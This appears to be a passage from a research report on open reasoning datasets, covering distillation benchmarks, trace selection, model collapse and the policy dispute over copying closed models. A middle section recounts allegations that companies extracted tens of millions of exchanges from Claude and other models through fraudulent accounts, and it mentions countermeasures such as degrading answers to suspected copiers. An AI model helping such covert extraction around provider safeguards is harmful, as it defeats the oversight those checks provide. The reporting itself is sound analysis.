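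A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 63.3 percent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 47 times as many examples, scored 66.7 in the same tests. The gap was wider on hard programming problems, where the first model scored 26.2 and DeepSeek's scored 38.2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the small dataset scored 20.0 on the AIME, compared with 43.3 for DeepSeek's. The dataset evidently helped the larger model much more than the smaller one.

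Hugging Face's *Open R1* is a more ambitious reconstruction, planned in three steps: reproduce the distilled models, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and take a pretrained model through the whole process. The project completed the first step in May 2025 with Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked traces from R1, a little over half the number of reasoning samples in DeepSeek's own set.

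Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* compares a model trained on this set with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so this is a fair test of the data. The model trained on the public set scored higher on the 2024 AIME (52.7 to 51.3), GPQA's science questions (52.8 to 52.4) and LiveCodeBench's programming problems (39.4 to 37.4), but lower on MATH-500 (89.0 to 93.5). Overall, the public dataset was about as good as DeepSeek's private one, at least for a model of this size.

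As of May 2026, Hugging Face had not marked either of the other two steps as complete. In its plan, it expected the reinforcement learning step to need new, large datasets of mathematics, reasoning and code. Copying R1's answers didn't help with that, because it doesn't produce new problems.

OpenThoughts, a collaboration between universities and companies including Stanford and Bespoke Labs, released successively larger fine-tuning datasets. When Bespoke Labs announced the first version, it pointed out that the datasets behind reasoning distillation remained closed. That version had 114,000 examples, 89,000 of them in mathematics. The second had a million, including about 600,000 from Open R1's mathematical data. The third, OpenThoughts3, had 1.2 million, and Ai2 later used it for Olmo 3.

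The table gives scores for models with 7 billion parameters, all measured by Guha and colleagues.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |
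| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 800,000 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 33.2 | 48.7 |

OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 over 12 benchmarks, while DeepSeek's model averaged 42.9. This comparison is less fair than Hugging Face's, because OpenThinker3 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, and DeepSeek's model started from the math version of Qwen2.5. The GPQA score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's model is also suspiciously low. DeepSeek reported 49.1, and Hugging Face measured 50.5 when it tried to reproduce that figure. Using DeepSeek's number would cut OpenThinker3's lead on GPQA from 20.5 points to 4.6, but would reduce its average lead only from 12.4 points to about 11.

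Scores for the same model vary a lot between testers. For DeepSeek's 7B model on the 2024 AIME, Bespoke Labs measured 43.3, Hugging Face 50.8 and Guha and colleagues 51.3, while DeepSeek reported 55.5. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A lead of one or two points means very little unless the testers average many attempts, as Hugging Face did with 64 per problem.

### Which choices mattered

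Before building OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good reasoning dataset. In each experiment, they changed one step in making the dataset, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code and science. They kept the best option at each step before testing the next. They set aside four other benchmarks until the end so that their choices couldn't be tailored to them.

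| Choice | Better option | Worse option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of mathematics questions | Best of 21: 38.1 | Worst: 24.4 | 13.7 |
| Number of sources for code | Best 2: 41.3 | Best 16: 36.4 | 4.9 |
| Which questions to keep | Hard ones | Random ones | 4 to 6 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | R1: 41.6 | 2.6 |
| Checking mathematics answers | Random selection: 41.6 | GPT check: 40.0 | 1.6 |
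| Answers per science question | 16: 36.2 | 1: 35.0 | 1.2 |

The source of the questions mattered most, but there was no clear pattern in which sources were good. Questions written by models did as well as those written by people. The top two sources for mathematics were the model-written OpenMathInstruct-2 and the mostly human-written NuminaMath. Adding more sources lowered the scores because the extra ones were worse and the added variety didn't make up for it.

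The team picked out hard questions by either asking a language model to rate their difficulty or having one answer them and keeping the questions with the longest answers. The first method worked best for code and the second for mathematics and science. Both beat the fast classifiers that developers use to filter web pages.

The result on answers per question is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 questions were at least as good as one answer to each of 31,600, but Toshniwal and colleagues had found that more distinct questions helped a lot when the number of solutions stayed the same. The length of the answers may explain the difference. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that R1's answers in the first OpenThoughts dataset averaged 6,000 tokens, and some passed 20,000. Sixteen traces that long probably differ from each other far more than sixteen short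 solutions do. The finding helps public datasets because new answers are much easier to get than new questions, but in OpenThoughts-Agent, extra traces eventually stopped helping.

Checking the answers did not help in mathematics, and in code and science no filter did clearly better than using all the data. A rule that removed answers with long paragraphs, similar to one DeepSeek used on its own data, lowered the average score from 41.6 to 38.0. Developers still have reason to check answers, because the effect may depend on model size. When Guha and colleagues removed the checks from the first OpenThoughts dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9 to 45.0, but a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 64.5 to 62.1. Most of their experiments used only the smaller size, so other conclusions might also change with a larger model.

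The most surprising result is that QwQ-32B's answers made better training data than R1's, even though R1 beats QwQ by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. A developer evidently can't choose a teacher model by its benchmark scores alone. In a smaller test on about 1,000 questions, models trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers (leaving aside whether its terms allow such use) scored 87.0 on MATH-500, while those trained on R1's scored 95.4.

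Training Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples raised its score from 43.2 to 83.8 on MATH-500 and from 0.3 to 30.3 on the 2025 AIME. This suggests that the dataset's gains don't come only from starting with Qwen, whose training data probably included MATH questions. The team also removed training questions that closely resembled the benchmarks. In a trial with 3,092 planted copies and near copies, their filter missed 12.

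### What makes a trace easy to learn from

Guha and colleagues found good teacher models by trial and error. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for traits of the reasoning traces themselves. They used Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, as the student and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the main teacher.

They first varied the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. Low temperatures produce similar traces that the student learns quickly, while high temperatures produce more varied traces that are harder to learn but cover more of what the teacher can do. Training on the low-temperature traces first and the high-temperature ones afterwards worked better than training on either set alone.

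They then selected traces by comparing the two models' probabilities. For a sentence of *n* tokens, to which a model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

*p* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose the teacher gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the student gives them 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The sentence scores 0.75 for the teacher and 0.35 for the student, so the teacher is much more likely than the student to write it. Yan and colleagues preferred traces with many such sentences.

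Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever is in the example. If the student already assigns a probability of 0.9 to a word in the example and the teacher assigns only 0.3, training pushes the student's probability even higher and further from the teacher's. This problem doesn't arise with sentences to which the teacher assigns a high probability.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
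|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at low temperature | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at high temperature | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at high temperature | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 low, then 50,000 high | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| 50,000 high, selected by probability | 85.0 | 79.2 |

Selection did slightly better than doubling the data. The gains are small for a 30-problem contest, but they went in the same direction in every comparison, including one with a different teacher. The final model, trained on 448,000 examples, scored 83.3 on the 2025 AIME, 30 points above OpenThinker3. However, it started from a newer and stronger student model, so the difference is weak evidence of how the two datasets compare.

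Yan and colleagues took their questions from existing public datasets. About 105,000 of them were mathematical, including some from NuminaMath and the Art of Problem Solving forums. So their dataset, like most of the earlier ones, added better answers to questions that were already public.

### Who writes the answers?

Public reasoning datasets now depend heavily on a few developers' models. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026), a post on a chart-sharing site, counts which models wrote the text in 27 widely used post-training datasets. In 2023, American models, mostly OpenAI's GPT family, wrote 82 percent of the rows. In 2024, the models were American and European. In 2025, Chinese models wrote 98 percent of the rows, and the post attributes most of the change to R1.

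These percentages are rough because a row can be a one-line instruction or a trace of 20,000 tokens, and one or two large releases make up most of each year's total. Counting rows also gives extra weight to datasets that repeat their questions, such as OpenThoughts3, which has 16 answers per question. Leaving out the largest 2025 dataset, from NVIDIA, lowers the Chinese share to 88 percent. Counting datasets instead of rows lowers it to 82 percent, since 9 of the 11 from that year used Chinese teachers. A sample of 11 is small, but Chinese models wrote most of the data by any of these measures. The main datasets in this reconstruction also use Chinese teachers, either R1 or QwQ.

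The count ends in 2025, so the pattern may already have changed. Yan and colleagues work at Alibaba, but their main teacher model was American. The Japanese LLM-jp team also used an open-weight OpenAI model to rewrite its mathematical text. Dataset builders seem to use whichever strong model has visible reasoning and a permissive licence, whatever country it comes from.

Dependence on stronger models is mostly a problem for future datasets. Nobody can take back the traces that are already public, or the copies of R1 that people have downloaded. But a public project that wants better answers has to wait for a better teacher model, and DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop releasing theirs.

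### What else does a student inherit?

A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning copies its style as well as its skill. DeepSeek designed R1's reasoning to have short paragraphs, a conversational tone and little formatting, and models trained on R1's traces learn to write this way too. R1 also tended to reason far too long about simple questions, which Guo and colleagues list among its weaknesses. Developers can't easily remove this tendency by dropping long traces. When Guha and colleagues dropped all traces longer than 8,192 tokens, the average score in their 12,000-example experiment fell from 51.4 to 42.3, although part of the drop may come from having fewer examples.

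Copying can also strengthen a student model's existing bad habits. Yan and colleagues sorted the sentences in two distilled models' answers by where they probably came from. Sentences typical of the teacher were more common in correct answers. Wrong answers seemed to contain more of the sentences that the teacher and the original student were about equally likely to produce, but that the distilled model was more likely to produce than either. This correlation doesn't show that those sentences caused the mistakes.

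A student also doesn't learn to deal with its own mistakes, because during training it always continues from the teacher's text. When Yan and colleagues had their student answer its training questions again, many of its answers were more than 1.5 times as long as the teacher's, especially for questions with long solutions. The researchers cut some of these answers off partway and had the teacher finish them. Training on 7,700 such examples raised the student's score on the 2025 AIME by only 0.6 points and left its 2024 score unchanged.

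Student models can also inherit their teacher's weaknesses. The original R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, and nearly all of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were single exchanges, so training on them teaches a student little about working as an agent.

Political slant is probably a smaller risk in these datasets than in general ones. OpenThoughts3 contains only mathematics, code and science, where a teacher model's political slant has little chance to appear. Chat data includes open-ended questions about the world, so a developer who used a Chinese or American model to write it would have more reason to test the student model for slant.

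## May open developers train on the output of closed models?

R1, QwQ, gpt-oss and the other models that generated the main public reasoning datasets have licences that let others train on their output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest closed models, forbid customers to use those models' output to build competing models, and all three have accused Chinese companies of doing it anyway.

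The ban matters for the data shortage because a model's answers to customers contain some of what it learned from expert-written problems and environments, even when the company keeps those private.

### Terms and licences

| Model | May others train on its output? | Reasoning shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Not to develop competing models | Summary |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Not to train competing models | Summary |
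| Gemini (Google) | Not to develop competing models | Summary |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Yes, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | No separate reasoning |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes, Apache 2.0 licence | In full |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Yes, Apache 2.0 licence | In full |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, MIT licence | In full |

The terms of use for closed models may restrict more than training another model to imitate them. Someone who uses a closed model to grade another model's answers or write its practice tasks is arguably using the closed model to develop the other one. It is also unclear when two models compete. A university that gives away a small model for research takes few customers from OpenAI, but its model can do some of the same tasks as OpenAI's.

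OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1 in September 2024, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. Summaries probably are less useful, since R1's traces lost much of their value when Guha and colleagues cut out the self-reflection, although a good summary might preserve more.

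### What law stands behind the terms?

Contract law gives closed developers their clearest claim, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a student uses a paid Claude account to generate 10,000 worked solutions and posts them online for others to train on, Anthropic can close the account and perhaps sue. Someone who downloads the solutions without ever having used Claude has not agreed to Anthropic's terms.

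Copyright could bind someone who never agreed to the model provider's terms, but it probably doesn't apply to the model's output. American copyright law requires a human author, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image whose only listed author was a machine. OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, but the customer still promises not to train a competing model on it.

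Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers sold to millions of people fit that description poorly, though hidden reasoning fits it better. The American statute allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so a company that lied to get access would be in a weaker legal position than an ordinary customer. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that neither this statute nor the main computer fraud law is likely to be enough against coordinated, state-affiliated copying.

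No American court seems to have ruled on whether a developer can enforce such a ban against a company that trained on its model's answers. Anthropic has publicly responded to the copying it alleges by banning accounts, adding safeguards and asking for government help, but it has not announced a lawsuit.

### What Anthropic alleges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation itself legitimate and widely used, but the company objects to competitors doing it covertly and against its terms. In June it told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). The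 September report named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
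| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. An agent can need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, so these aren't counts of training examples. The companies also used some exchanges for purposes other than collecting answers to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, Alibaba used it to help develop environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks with solutions and tests. If so, these companies used a closed model to make the kinds of data that are scarcest in public.

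Anthropic also says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude, including some that contained names, email addresses and company data. That would be a privacy problem whether or not the copying is allowed.

Anthropic has published its conclusions and some of its reasons, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. It says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It reports tracing DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matching Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If these specific details are accurate, an innocent explanation is hard to imagine. The Washington think tank SCSP strongly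 favours action against the copying, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* still describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

### The American agencies' advisory

In early September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that such copying is the core of the companies' development strategy.

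Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out in September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates of the copying would still be wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, although OpenAI gives it away under a licence that permits this use.

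The claim that Moonshot covertly copied Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 also calls for caution. A senior White House official made the claim in July, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, and the agencies repeated it in September. However, Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. Fable had been public only since June, and export controls cut off access for part of that month, so any copying from it must have come late in K3's training.

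### The replies

DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when R1's paper was under review at *Nature*. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Their answer covered only R1. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. They quoted a former research dean at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic named SenseTime three months later.

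China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the advisory provided no evidence, and cite the ministry's claim that many American companies have trained on the output of Chinese models. The open projects already described did so, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had given permission, which makes the claim a poor defence.

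### How much did copying help?

The benchmark evidence doesn't fully support the agencies' word "core." SCSP estimates that the Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to 9 by that November. In later scores, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. The lag was therefore smallest more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure, although the agencies date DeepSeek's copying from late 2024. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says the scores can't separate these gains from the effects of copying.

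Better evidence would come from what happens when copying gets harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least one company had been relying on distilled data.

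### Bills and sanctions

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April 2026. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that it would require an assessment of foreign copying from closed American models and a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions and trade blacklisting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, but The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, lists the full House vote as pending. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

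The day after the committee's vote, the White House issued a memo on foreign distillation, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* discusses alongside the bill. The administration promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed that it committed to exploring measures but not to taking any. He also doubts that restrictions short of a ban would work, because selling access to American models in China is too profitable.

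In June the administration held back a plan to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The reason for the proposed listing was DeepSeek's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. Zhipu was already on the list, but Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

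A second, bipartisan bill followed on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee still listed imposing costs on illicit extraction as a task for the government.

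According to Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), critics of the first bill object that its definition of the offence relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They want the bill to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, require a public summary of the evidence for each company on the list, and explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

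### Free-riding or pulling up the ladder?

The first argument for restrictions is about cost. A lab pays for experts, vendors and computing to teach a model a skill, and a competitor can then buy examples of that skill for the price of the model's answers. Anthropic told lawmakers that this turns "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. The issue matters more to Washington because the United States leads in computing power. Just Security cites an estimate that the country controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. That lead is worth less if a company can copy the results.

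Supporters of restrictions also argue that a model trained on another model's output doesn't inherit its safeguards. Anthropic reports this from its research, and says the new model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is a serious concern, but much of it applies to any capable open-weight model, however its developer trained it. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing safeguards from a model with public weights at a few thousand dollars in computing.

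Opponents answer that the leading labs built their own models from other people's work. Fortune (2026) compared the February allegations with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The comparison weakens the closed developers' case, since the authors had copyright in their books and a model's output probably has none. If the terms are enforceable, a few companies that trained on other people's text without permission can stop everyone else from training on their models' output, and newcomers lose the cheapest way to catch up.

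Much of this argument mixes a complaint about fraud with one about competition. Using false identities would be wrong even if the terms allowed training, but that doesn't mean a university with an account in its own name should have to avoid the best available teacher model. A rule against fraud could punish the conduct that Anthropic describes without barring such a university from training on closed models' output.

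### What open projects lose

Academic projects once relied on closed models for training data. In 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca for under $500 from 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and restricted it to non-commercial use partly because of OpenAI's terms. Two years later most of the large reasoning datasets used open-weight teachers, partly because of such terms and partly because R1's output included the kind of reasoning that developers of closed models hid.

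Open projects still use closed models for other jobs. DeepMath-103K used GPT-4o to filter its problems, and TMax used Gemini 3 Pro to write its tasks. Whether the terms allow this depends on how broadly one reads them. So far, closed developers have aimed their public accusations at large companies, but a university would have little money to defend itself if it were accused.

Open developers who obey the terms probably lose little in mathematics. In a small test by Guha and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers made worse training data than R1's, so the strongest permitted teachers may be good enough. Developers are likely to lose more when they train agents. Anthropic says the copying concentrated on agent work, tool use and coding, and companies would hardly take such risks for data they could get as easily from an open-weight model.

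A project that publishes its training data also publishes evidence of which model wrote it, while a company that releases only weights can keep that evidence private. The terms are therefore harder for open-data projects to evade than for the companies that Anthropic accuses.

Open projects may still benefit from the copying. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's output to help train Qwen3.5, the model family that TMax starts from. If so, projects that never used Claude have gained some of its skill by building on Qwen3.5, which Alibaba's licence allows them to train further.

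Efforts to stop copying can also affect honest researchers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected copiers. A researcher flagged by mistake could unknowingly collect degraded answers, which would spoil an evaluation or a training set.

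Open developers may also find it harder to get the teacher models they are allowed to use. The House Homeland Security Committee says some new licences for Chinese models require certain large companies to reach a separate agreement with the developer. It also cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

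## Can synthetic data at scale close the gap?

Models can write new problems faster than people can, at a rate limited by spending on computing. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,225 difficult problems in mathematics, science and other subjects that models wrote, solved and checked. Fees for writing and checking came to about $2,000, or 22 cents a problem. By comparison, labs reportedly pay experts at least $200 for one task with its grader.

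Checking also improves the data, at least in some settings. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that a verified subset of a synthetic dataset can be much better for training than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written set. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that simple correctness rules can matter as much as dataset size. However, the OpenThoughts experiments found no benefit from checking mathematics answers when training a small model.

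The most hopeful argument is that each new open-weight model produces better training data than the last. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on OpenThoughts-114K, a public set of R1's traces from early 2025. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 81.6 to 60.5. They then had a newer and much larger Alibaba model solve a sample of the same questions. Training on those solutions raised the score to 83.3. The sample was about a twelfth of the full set, which may explain part of the difference, but the newer solutions probably explain more.

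### Does training on model output ruin models?

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (July 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed that a series of models can deteriorate if each one learns from the output of the one before. They called this model collapse.

Rare cases disappear first. Most solutions to the pencil problem multiply 18 by 24 and then divide by 27, but a few might cancel 18/27 to 2/3 and take two-thirds of 24. Suppose a model cancels first with probability *q* and writes *M* solutions for the next model to learn from. The chance that none of them shows the rarer method is

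*P* = (1 − *q*)ᴹ

If the model cancels first in one of every 1,000 solutions on average, there is a 37 percent chance that a set of 1,000 solutions will contain no example of this method. The next model would then have none to learn from. Even if the method survives, its share drifts at random from one generation to the next. In a simple version of this process, where each model copies the proportions in its data exactly, chance eventually eliminates every method but one.

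Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small, 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

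Developers don't normally throw away their human-written text, though. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models' error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

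They also proved a version of this for linear models. With replacement, the error after *n* generations grows in proportion to *n*. With accumulation, it grows no faster than

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds 1.65, because each new generation makes up a smaller share of the data. After ten generations it is 1.55, compared with 10 for replacement.

Limiting the damage from synthetic data doesn't guarantee a good model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That result is hard to reconcile with Olmo 3, whose mathematics scores more than doubled during midtraining on a mix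 whose purpose-made mathematical data was all synthetic.

A larger experiment from October 2026 is more relevant to current practice. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. They had it rewrite the same web text as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists, and mathematical explanations. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites.

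At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original and rewritten text produced a better model than any number of passes over the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at the smallest computing budget to 71 percent at the largest. Roberts and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not how well they solve problems, and tested only one generation of rewriting. Even so, a model can evidently learn more from text that a model no bigger than itself has rewritten.

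Verifiers offer only partial protection over many generations. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that their benefit depends on the number of samples and on how biased and selective the verifier is. An answer matcher can reject wrong solutions to the pencil problem, but it can't bring back a correct method the model has stopped using. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their original data, but model collapse doesn't rule out synthetic data as a remedy for the shortage.

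### How quickly do the gains shrink?

Falling returns are a more immediate problem. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, selected about 520,000 mathematical web pages and had large open-weight models write questions based on them and answer those questions. This produced 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. They fine-tuned Llama models on increasing amounts of this data and found that the results fit the formula

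*L* = *B* / (*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*

Here *L* is the error rate on the MATH benchmark and *D* is the number of synthetic tokens. *D*ₗ stands for what the model had already learned in pretraining, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data of this kind. *B* and β are constants that set how fast the error falls.

| Synthetic tokens | MATH score, 3B model | MATH score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
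| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| 10 billion (predicted) | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| 250 billion (predicted) | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4 | 83.2 |

Increasing the training data from 4.5 billion to 50 billion tokens should add 7.3 points to the larger model's score, while going from 250 billion to 4 trillion should add only 1.8. Qin and colleagues estimate that the plateau starts at about 300 billion tokens, but that is 67 times as much data as they trained on, so the figure is very rough. The curves also predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one, which is hard to believe.

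Better data can raise scores past this plateau. The OpenThoughts team got a Llama 3.1 8B model to 83.8 on a 500-problem sample of MATH with 100,000 long reasoning traces. That is slightly above what Qin and colleagues' formula predicts for 4 trillion tokens of their own data. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) reports that a stronger teacher has a similar effect in mathematics and physics. Adding answers to a fixed set of questions kept improving the student's scores, but by less each time, and the scores levelled off later with a stronger teacher.

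More varied questions can also delay the plateau. Qin and colleagues generated up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 web pages in different ways. Rephrasing the questions already on the pages soon stopped helping, but combining concepts kept raising scores up to the largest set they tried. In the broadest version, a model lists the topics on each page. A program then links topics that appear together and follows the links to pick a combination for a new question. Starting from the pencil problem, this method might combine equal sharing with probability to produce a question about how likely it is that a random number of boxes can be shared equally among 27 classes.

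Studies disagree about whether adding new questions improves training data more than adding new solutions. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 64,000 programming tasks with one solution each made better training data than 16,000 tasks with four solutions, which beat 8,000 with eight. But in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), 500 competition problems with 128 traces each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four. One possible explanation is that competition problems reuse a fairly small set of techniques, so a few hundred problems cover most of them.

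For training agents, variety seems to matter more than quantity. In *DIVE* (2026), 12,000 examples covering four fields prepared a model for unfamiliar tasks better than 48,000 examples from finance alone. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) reports that adding more data from several existing generators lowered scores on a test of using software tools, apparently because the examples were too alike. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains the simplest case in theory, where an exact repeat of a prompt and its answer adds no information. Generating more examples from the few public environments is therefore unlikely to make up for the shortage of agent data.

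### Can a student surpass its teacher?

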